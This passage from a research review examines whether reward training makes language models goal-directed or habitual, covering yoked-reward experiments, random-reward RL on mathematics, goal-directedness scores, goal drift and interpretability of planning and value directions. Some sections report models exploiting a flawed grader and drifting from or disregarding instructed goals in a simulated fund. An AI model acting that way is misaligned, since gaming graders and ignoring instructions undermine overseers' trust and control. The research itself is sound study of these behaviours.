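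Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave B-then-A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies in only 634. The trained answer became rare once rewards stopped depending on it, which is consistent with successful contingency degradation. But a yoked copy could stop giving the answer without representing anything about what the answer achieved, because B-then-A still carried a penalty of 0.2 and the updates directly lowered the probability of penalized answers.

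Schulz then trained every copy, again by reward, to produce a sequence of two new symbols, and repeated this for each of the four possible sequences. He measured how much each copy's expected reward, after costs, rose from its starting level. The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is 0.01 of expected reward. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both kinds of copy reached about the same performance after 16 updates, so control affected only how fast they learned.

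A head start can't explain the whole difference. When the target was the same symbol twice, the copies with control were initially 2.4 and 0.9 points less likely than their twins to produce it, but after four updates they were 9.7 and 12.2 points more likely. The advantage also appeared with eight other starting checkpoints, averaging 3.02 points, and with four checkpoints of the larger Qwen3-1.7B, averaging 3.90. In the eight-checkpoint replication, the advantage was close to zero when the target was the reverse of the rewarded sequence, which all copies had kept practising in a second game.

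### The matched clone

A difference between twins could mean that control helped one copy or that its absence harmed the other. To tell which, Schulz added reference copies that practised only the second game and received no rewards. He also trained matched clones, which imitated the answers of the copies with control in the same order. The table shows how much faster each kind of copy learned the new task than the reference copies did.

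| Copy | What it learned from in the first phase | Later gain over the reference copies |
|---|---|---|
| With control | Its own answers, with rewards that followed them | 3.81 points |
| Matched clone | Imitation of the controlling copy's answers | 3.35 points |
| Yoked | Its own answers, with its twin's rewards | 0.56 points |

The yoked copies did about as well as the reference copies (interval −0.22 to 1.50). Unlike the dogs, they showed little or no harm from lacking control, so the advantage came mostly from control helping the copies that had it.

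The clone allows a direct comparison of imitation and reward, which the earlier studies lacked. It was trained on the same answers as the reward-trained copy, but without rewards, and got 88% of the benefit. Schulz gives no interval for the clone, so the remaining 0.46 points could be chance. Most of the apparent benefit of reward in this experiment could therefore have come from training consistently on one answer. However, nearly 99% of the controlling copies' answers in the original eight pairs were the same sequence, so there was little to learn from reward that couldn't be learned by imitation. Imitation and reward might differ more in a task where the right answer varies.

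### The same answers with different rewards

The second experiment used answers written in advance, so that both copies in a pair trained on the same sequences in the same order. Every update contained eight games, two of which had the answer B-then-A, and exactly two games earned a reward. In one copy, the rewards always went to the two B-then-A games. In the other, they went to two games chosen without regard to the answers. For B-then-A, ΔP (the difference an answer makes to the chance of reward) was 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second. There were no costs for either copy.

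Schulz then used imitation to teach both copies in each pair a different task, with three new symbols and three answers in a row. Over the first eight updates, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 8.67 points more in the probability of a fully correct sequence (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and they were ahead in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points higher. The measure subtracts this lead, but a higher start can change how fast a probability rises.

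This is good evidence that how rewards are assigned can matter even when the answers are the same, but weaker evidence that reward has an advantage over imitation. In the first copy, every update favoured B-then-A, while in the second the updates favoured different sequences and partly undid one another. Schulz leaves open whether faster learning requires rewards that follow the answers, or only updates that consistently favour the same behaviour. Imitating a consistent expert also provides such updates, and the success of the clones suggests that this may be enough.

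### Fast learning and goal-directed action

Neither experiment tested whether a copy acts to bring about an outcome. A copy that learns quickly might only be forming new habits quickly. Schulz also used the weights of each copy from the first experiment to build a simplified linear model that predicted how fast the copy would learn. The predictions were accurate when each copy kept its own response to a training step. When he gave both twins the same response and let only their starting answers differ, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. So control had changed how further training moved the answers, but that change may not affect how a copy acts when nobody is training it.

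A true contingency-degradation test would freeze the weights after the first phase and show each copy a log, as in the storeroom. Suppose nine out of ten logged games earned a reward whatever the answer, and answering B first still reduced the total by 0.2. B-then-A would now earn 0.7 on average, and A-then-A 0.9. If both copies understood the log but only the reward-trained one stopped answering B first, the clone's persistence would have to come from how it had learned the answer, since both had practised it equally often.

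### Random rewards that improve mathematics

Training on random rewards resembles training only the yoked twin. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on mathematics problems, but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Random rewards raised this by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

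Most other model families gained nothing from random rewards, but there are exceptions. The table includes later results from Chen and colleagues, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Test | Change with random rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
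| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | +21.4 points | Shao and colleagues |
| Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models | MATH-500 | Usually none, or a decline | Shao and colleagues |
| Llama-8B, trained on a stronger model's answers | MATH-500 | +11.0 points in 100 steps, then a sharp drop | Chen and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B, end of pre-training | Generated arithmetic | +4.3 points on average | Mao and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B, early in mid-training | Generated arithmetic | +26.8 points on average | Mao and colleagues |
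| OLMo 3, after SFT | School mathematics | From 86% to about 32% | Clay and colleagues |

Mid-training is a later part of a model's initial training that uses more carefully selected text. Of the eight runs behind the large average there, four ended between 59% and 78%, and the others did much worse. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints of the same model, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

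### An existing response becomes more common

Training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use Python more often, which is the clearest sign of what those rewards strengthened. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Shao and colleagues found that 60.9% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

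If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5%. That is a gain of 10 points, nearly half of the total. This estimate is rough because the model may have tended to use Python for problems that suited it.

Shao and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening directly. They made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so using more Python helps only a model that is already good at it.

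The random rewards carried no information about which answers were correct, so the model could not have learned from them that Python works. The gains suggest that the model already had a useful way of answering and that training made it more common. Shao and colleagues say in a 2026 revision that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Ordinary RL may do more than RL with random rewards. With correct rewards, the model's use of Python also rose at first, but later fell as its plain-language answers improved. This reversal didn't occur with random rewards. Frequent use of Python isn't necessarily a habit, even when rewards don't depend on correctness. Python helped this model solve the user's problem, so a model acting on the user's behalf would also have had reason to use it.

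Clay and colleagues report a case where strengthening a model's existing responses did harm. They trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its answers became slightly more predictable, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell by more than half, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. When they trained it on 10,000 varied prompts instead, its answers eventually became much less predictable and all three scores collapsed. Their explanation is that narrow training with random rewards strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if that is usually right.

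### Competing explanations

Random rewards produce no average change under the basic policy gradient, so Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because 20% more would be 1.08, but it can reach the lower limit at 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes on the common token but no upward ones, so random pushes that would otherwise cancel out tend to make it more probable.

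Without clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, though accuracy in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed flat when simpler algorithms were used with random rewards. In a small choice problem without language, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while the basic policy gradient did not.

Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the same Qwen model. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of its tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They argue that stronger models benefit from random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong, so fewer mistakes are rewarded by chance. Results vary so much between runs that neither set of experiments settles what clipping contributes.

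Memorised answers offer a third explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards improved it steadily. They also found that much of its gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the model did far better without the standard chat template even before reinforcement fine-tuning.

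Memorization can't explain every case, because Mao and colleagues got their large gains on generated problems. They also tested whether a model's accuracy determines its gain. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. In each comparison, both checkpoints were randomly rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

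In another experiment, every maths question was replaced with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from meaningless questions, so training probably strengthened a way of responding to the instruction. But 68.5% was the luckiest run's result, and identifying that run required knowing the correct answers.

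These explanations differ about the algorithm, but they all attribute the improvement to what the model had learned before RL. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine control, and the storeroom experiment could include one too. If a copy trained on random rewards passed the devaluation test as often as the ordinary RL copy, then passing the test would not require rewards that depend on the model's answers.

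### Partly random rewards

Real graders usually fall between these extremes. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a grader's reliability by

J = P(reward | correct answer) − P(reward | wrong answer).

J is ΔP with a correct answer as the action. Theory predicts that learning slows as J falls towards zero, becomes random drift at zero, and collapses below zero. In one experiment the survey covers, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced J from 1 to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4, so the result depends on the model here too.

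Grading mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Neither result shows whether the model was seeking the grader's approval.

Schulz suggests that a model trained on noisy rewards might also learn its next task more slowly. He proposes to test this in a real training run by randomly reassigning the rewards for a growing share of prompts. Freezing the model at each level of noise and running the degradation test would also show whether it becomes more sensitive to what its answers achieve when rewards depend more closely on those answers.

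## Tests of planning and goal pursuit in trained models

Devaluation and contingency degradation tests change something after training and check whether behaviour changes in response. More studies state a goal in the prompt and measure how well a model pursues it. They test skills that pressing a lever hardly requires, such as gathering information, planning several steps ahead and keeping to a goal over a long task. But most of them compare finished models from different developers, so they provide little evidence about the effects of reward or imitation.

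### How much of its ability a model uses

A model can miss a goal because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only unused ability as a lack of goal-directedness. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result that the model's abilities allow. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

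Nobody can observe R* directly, so the researchers predict it from subtasks. In their simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves that error. The researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record how far off it is. They then simulate the tower task by adding errors from this record to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that look tallest. R* is the average tower height over 10,000 simulations.

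Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm high. The possible towers are 19, 18 and 17 cm, so a random pair averages 18 cm. If the simulation picks the tallest tower 80% of the time and the middle one 20%, R* is 18.8. The model itself measures each block only once, and builds the tallest tower 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, for an average of 18.4. Its score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A model that is worse at measuring might have an R* of only 18.4, and would score 1 if its towers averaged 18.4 cm.

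The researchers used four main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the tallest pair | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
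| Plan and execute | Build those towers, although some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text appears | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Build the towers without knowing the heights | All of the above |

The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most fell short of their predicted best, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. After measuring each block once, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure several times, but it built a poor tower without doing so. Conversation length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when the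 models managed the whole task themselves.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and that order largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least on block-building tasks. A model can score high without performing perfectly. No model was perfect at planning and building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

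Everitt and colleagues also tried to change the motivation of Gemini 2.0 Flash through prompts. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the predicted best. Telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made them worse. The discouraging prompt is the nearest thing in the study to devaluation, since it lowers the apparent value of the outcome. But it can also be read as an instruction to make less effort, so the model could have built worse towers because it was following that instruction.

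### Why a habitual model can score well

A model that acts from habit can earn as much as one that plans. Suppose a copy of the storeroom model always calls tool A at the north hatch and tool B at the south hatch, purely out of habit. It earns an average of 0.8 per turn, the highest possible, and gets a score of 1. Random answers earn about 0.23 per turn.

Now tea becomes worthless. The copy still calls for it, losing 0.1 each time, but continues to earn 0.8 from coffee. If the two hatches come up equally often, the copy averages 0.35, compared with 0.40 for a perfect planner and about 0.08 for random answers. Its score is still about 0.84 because the average combines its useless calls for tea with its good calls for coffee. At the north hatch alone, the best policy is to wait and earn nothing. Random answers lose about 0.07 there and the copy loses 0.10, which gives it a score of −0.5. An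 experimenter can therefore use the measure to detect a habit, but only by changing an outcome's value and scoring the affected action separately.

A low score can also mislead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times. A model that stops early might be pursuing brevity instead. The researchers left fine-tuning experiments to future work, so it is unknown whether reinforcement fine-tuning raises the score more than imitation does.

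### Useful and useless keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested gpt-oss-20b in mazes, varying whether an object was useful while keeping the goal the same. The model saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, so it could take a detour that was useful only because it made a later step possible.

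The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were inefficient, and some of those would approach the key by chance. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half if it had no preference and the layout didn't favour either route. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

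Removing the door resembles contingency degradation, because fetching the key no longer helps. But the researchers had not trained the model to collect keys, so its tendency to pick them up probably comes from earlier training, perhaps on text about games. Picking up the key on the equally short route doesn't make the path longer, so a planner has no reason to avoid it. The 17% figure is better evidence of behavior that doesn't depend on its consequences, though the study does not show whether either kind of fine-tuning caused it.

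In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why the same model makes bad moves in such mazes. They estimated what the model believed about its position and how much it valued each square, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way.

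This fits the idea that written reasoning helps a model act on what it knows. However, the sizes of the losses are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

### Knowing the best action and taking it

The knowing-doing gap is a failure to act on correct knowledge. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in a game where the player has 50 presses and several buttons, each with an unknown average payout. They also trained models by RL on such games, so their study is more relevant here than comparisons of finished models.

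To measure the gap, they asked the open model Gemma 2 27B to follow a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB gives each button the score

average payout + √(2 · ln(total presses) / presses of this button)

and presses the button with the highest score. The second term favours buttons that the player knows little about. After 11 presses, it adds about 1.1 for a button pressed four times and 0.8 for one pressed seven times. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating any.

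The model's calculations identified the right button in about nine steps out of ten. In those steps, it pressed that button only 24% of the time and pressed the best button it had already tried 64% of the time. In one transcript, it wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and high priority, then pressed green because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

This is a clear failure to follow the algorithm, but it isn't much like a habit, because a model that presses the button with the best rewards so far is responding to outcomes, though without exploring enough. Exploring can also gain little when few presses remain. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, makes the related objection that earlier evidence for the gap doesn't establish how much a correct inference was worth, so it can't determine how much an agent lost by not acting on it. The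 benchmark instead compares each agent to an ideal reasoner with the same information.

Schmied and colleagues also found an error closer to habit. They filled the prompt with up to 100 repetitions of the same button press. Without any change to its weights, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, then tended to press that button again even when another had given a higher reward. It did so in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

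The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with RL, using the payouts as rewards and letting the models reason before each press. They tested both models on new games. They also trained the 2B model to play noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Gemma 2 2B | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten buttons tried in 50 presses | 40% | About 52% |
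| Copies the repeated button, 0 to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Copies the repeated button, 0 to 100 repetitions | 96% | 67% |
| Average result against a random opponent | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average result against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

Reward training made the small model less likely to repeat an action merely because it was frequent. This is some of the best evidence that RL can weaken a habit-like response. The improvement is less impressive because the model mostly replaced the copying with presses on buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far. With up to ten repetitions, the share of presses on those buttons rose from 8% to 35%, while the share on the best button so far rose only from about 22% to 30%. Some of the presses on other buttons were presumably useful exploration, but a model that had simply become less predictable would show the same pattern.

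Schmied and colleagues conclude that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap directly only in the 27B model, which they did not train. The smaller models they trained struggled with the calculations. The before-and-after numbers therefore measure exploration, copying and success, not how often a model acts on a correct calculation.

The gains also depended on reasoning. When the 2B model had to answer without it, RL barely raised its performance to that of the untrained model with reasoning. In one set of games, the untrained 9B model did better than the RL-trained one, perhaps because 50 presses were too few for the extra exploration to help.

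Imitation led to payouts at least as high as reward training did. The researchers trained copies of the 2B model on 32,000 games played by UCB, either with the calculations written out or with the button presses alone. Both copies performed about as well as the algorithm, while the reward-trained model fell short of it. The copies learned from different games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, but it doesn't support the idea that a model needs reward to learn to explore.

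*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods more directly on games of this kind. Both SFT on expert play and RL with several reward schemes brought models' performance close to that of standard algorithms, even in games six times longer than those in training. But both made models more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early, which sometimes led to very poor results. The reward scheme may matter more than the choice between reward and imitation. When Schmied and colleagues gave the 2B model an extra point for each new button it tried, the share of buttons it tried rose from 50% to 70%.

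A smaller test in *PaperGuide* (2026) measured how often correct reasoning led to the correct action in a game with three options. In steps where its reasoning was correct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers acted correctly 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the two models reasoned correctly in only 16.5% and 13.7% of steps, which is worse than guessing, so the results may partly reflect trouble with the instructions or the format.

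### Choices in two steps

The games with buttons have only one step, so they can't distinguish a player that remembers payouts from one that predicts where its choices lead. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-step task that psychologists use to make this distinction. The player picks one of two symbols, which leads to one of two screens, then picks again and may win money.

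Suppose symbol A leads to the left screen 70% of the time and to the right screen otherwise, while symbol B does the opposite. A player picks A, unexpectedly lands on the right screen, and wins. A player who only remembers which choices won will be more likely to pick A again, while one who uses the structure of the game will be more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to the right screen. The table gives invented probabilities of repeating the first choice.

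| Last round | Remembers payouts (model-free) | Uses the structure (model-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Usual screen, no win | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unusual screen, win | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Unusual screen, no win | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The standard measure is the effect of winning after the usual screen minus its effect after the unusual one. It is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for the model-free player and 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 for the model-based player.

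Gillan and colleagues found that people who show more model-based learning in the two-step game are also more sensitive to devaluation. The same may not hold for language models. A model learns the game from the results in its prompt, whereas fine-tuning strengthens a response by changing the model's weights. The model could therefore use the structure of a new game well and still repeat a trained tool call after the outcome has lost its value.

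Binz and Schulz gave the task to GPT-3 in 2023 and found signs of model-based choice. In 2024, CogBench included it among seven psychological experiments on 35 models. Asking a model to step back and consider the problem in general terms made its choices more model-based, so the measure depends partly on the prompt. CogBench also linked RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, to better overall performance, but the models it compared differed in many other ways.

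A newer comparison has a similar problem. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that, across 19 open models, the type of training predicted success better than size did. Models trained for extended reasoning, largely by RL, generally did better than the others. But these models could reason at length, while the base models were limited to a single token, so the advantage could come from the reasoning itself. A fair test of training methods would give the two-step task to an RL copy and its matched clone, with and without written reasoning.

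### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Repetition in the prompt can also make an agent drift from its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the overall goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the model first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. This phase lasted up to 64 rounds. The model then had to return to the overall goal by buying low-emission stocks and selling the others.

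The researchers compared each run with one in which the model had pursued low emissions from the start. If a model put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after the profit phase, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measured how much more of the model's final portfolio remained in stocks it should have sold than in the comparison run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profits. Its worst failure was keeping a few stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and they were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the new ones.

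This resembles a devaluation test after different amounts of practice. High-emission stocks were worth buying in the first phase but not in the second, and more practice made it harder for the model to switch. But the practice took place in the prompt, where the model could read its own earlier actions. The model also had explicit instructions to sell high-emission stocks once the profit phase was over, so a model that kept them was disregarding an instruction as well as the devaluation.

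To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long string of one repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the users' messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the same meaningless sentence. Drift grew with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. They conclude that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

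If copying causes the drift, RL might reduce it, since RL made Gemma 2 2B less likely to repeat a frequent button. RL might instead increase drift if the training tasks reward agents for continuing whatever has worked so far. The fund experiment can't be used to tell which is right, because its four models had different training histories and none was a reasoning model. Arike and colleagues also advise against using it to compare newer models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A longer version could still compare an RL copy with its matched clone. Both would continue from the same record of the profit phase, so neither would have a more repetitive history to copy.

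## Evidence from inside the network

A habit and a plan can produce the same tool call through different computations. At the north hatch of the storeroom, a habitual copy goes straight from "north hatch" to tool A, while a planning copy selects A based on the tea it brings and the value of that tea. If an experimenter could lower the value of tea inside the network without changing the prompt, the planning copy would stop calling A and the habitual copy would continue. Because the prompt wouldn't mention the change, the planning copy's response couldn't be explained as following an instruction. Schulz and Scheuber's plan to silence a whole pathway requires separate parts that networks rarely have, but researchers can already edit smaller pieces of a network's activity.

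As a network processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these lists that corresponds to some piece of information, such as whether an outcome is good or bad. If h is the list and v is a direction of length 1, they can do three things:

- read the direction, by computing v · h
- steer along it, by replacing h with h + αv
- remove it, by replacing h with h − (v · h)v.

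With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the reading is 3, steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removal gives (0, 4). A successful reading shows that the information is present, and successful steering shows that moving h along v can change behaviour. Removal is a better test of whether the model normally uses v, which neither of the other two shows.

### A network that learned to plan

The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by model-free RL over 250 million moves. The agent is a recurrent network with no built-in planner or model of the game. Its activations form a grid that matches the 8 × 8 board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

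Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such sequences, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's activations at each square of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. They did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network itself had probably computed much of the answer.

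The combined predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became more accurate although the board had not changed. Extra computation would not have improved the routes if the network's response to the board were fixed.

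The researchers edited these routes to test whether they guide the agent. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way to its target. The agent normally takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short way. They also edited one other square, adding a direction that points down the long way. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long way, for edits to each of its three layers.

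| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random edits of similar size also made the agent take the long route fairly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. The rest is hard to explain without planning, because in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the whole planned route changed after the edit, including squares they had not edited.

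This shows that model-free training can produce planning, but not that it usually does. The network's grid suits a board game unusually well, and the researchers leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment. They also had no copy of the network trained by imitation to compare it with.

Planning is also not enough for goal-directed action in the sense used here, because an agent could plan skilfully towards an outcome and keep doing so after the outcome had lost all value. The edits changed the route the agent took to put boxes on targets, but they did not change that aim or the value of achieving it.

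### A direction for good and bad outcomes

Work on language models has looked more directly at how networks represent the value of outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used RL to train small models in text mazes made of emoji with no obvious good or bad associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and the rest a very small penalty. They then averaged a model's activations over runs that ended on the rewarded emoji, subtracted the average over other runs, and did the same for the penalised emoji.

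The two resulting directions were nearly opposite. Steering the model in the penalised direction made it refuse more requests, express less confidence and abandon lines of reasoning more often, even on tasks unrelated to mazes. Steering it in the rewarded direction had the opposite effects.

Two further results count against the idea that reward gave the model a sense of value. The same directions had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so RL had linked the maze to a scale of value that already existed. The effects also largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced RL with SFT.

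The opposition between the two directions may depend on how well the model has learned the task. An ongoing replication, which davidafrica published as *functional-wellbeing*, measures the cosine between the directions, which is −1 if they are exactly opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. In the later layers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cosine averaged +0.15 early in training and −0.86 once the model had mastered the maze. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, it was +0.09 at the end of training. These results come from only a handful of runs, but they are what we should expect if any method that teaches the maze produces the opposition.

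### Before and after reward training

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses such a direction or merely has it. They trained Qwen3-4B by RL as Han and colleagues had, and tested it before and after training on the same set of smaller mazes. In each test maze, a wind carried the agent onto a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the tile three moves beforehand. The researchers found the direction by subtracting the average activations after bad outcomes from the average after good ones.

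The first test measured how much the direction helps predict future points beyond the agent's position, its progress and a few other quantities. Before RL, all the predictors together explained 20.4% of the variation in future points. The direction contributed 0.7 percentage points, or about 3% of the explained variation. After RL, the predictors explained 26.0%, and the direction contributed 9.8 percentage points, or about 38% of the explained variation.

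They then removed the direction and examined the moves the model made between the announcement and the wind. They measured the distance between the model's move probabilities after a good announcement and after a bad one. For example, if a model goes north with probability 0.6 after good news and 0.5 after bad news, and otherwise goes east, the distance is 0.1.

| Qwen3-4B | Before RL | After RL |
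|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the explained variation in future points | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Distance between moves after good and bad news | 0.239 | 0.113 |
| Same distance with the direction removed | 0.235 | 0.091 |
| Reduction | 1.8% | 19.3% |

The reduction was small enough to be chance before RL, but after RL it was clearly larger than the reduction from removing random directions. The percentage rose partly because the trained model reacted less to the news overall, but the absolute reduction also grew about fivefold, from 0.004 to 0.022. Four-fifths of the trained model's reaction still remained. The researchers edited only three layers at the last token of the prompt, so the model may have recovered the information from earlier tokens or used a different route.

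The results from before RL also show that steering can be misleading. Pushing the model along the direction by as much as a bad announcement normally does changed 3.8% of its moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But removing the direction hardly affected the model's response to the news.

These results are the best available evidence that RL makes a language model depend more on an internal signal of value, but they come from one training run. A second run, which used smaller batches and a different schedule and earned less reward, raised the direction's share to only 8.8%.

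### Value without a goal

A signal that predicts future reward isn't proof of planning, because a model-free agent's stored values also predict reward until the value of an outcome changes. Li and colleagues tested something close to such a change by altering which tile symbols earned and lost points. In the trained model, a direction fitted under one rule still separated good outcomes from bad ones almost as well under the other. But the environment also reported each gain or loss directly, and they replayed moves from earlier runs, so the test can't show whether the model would have acted on the change.

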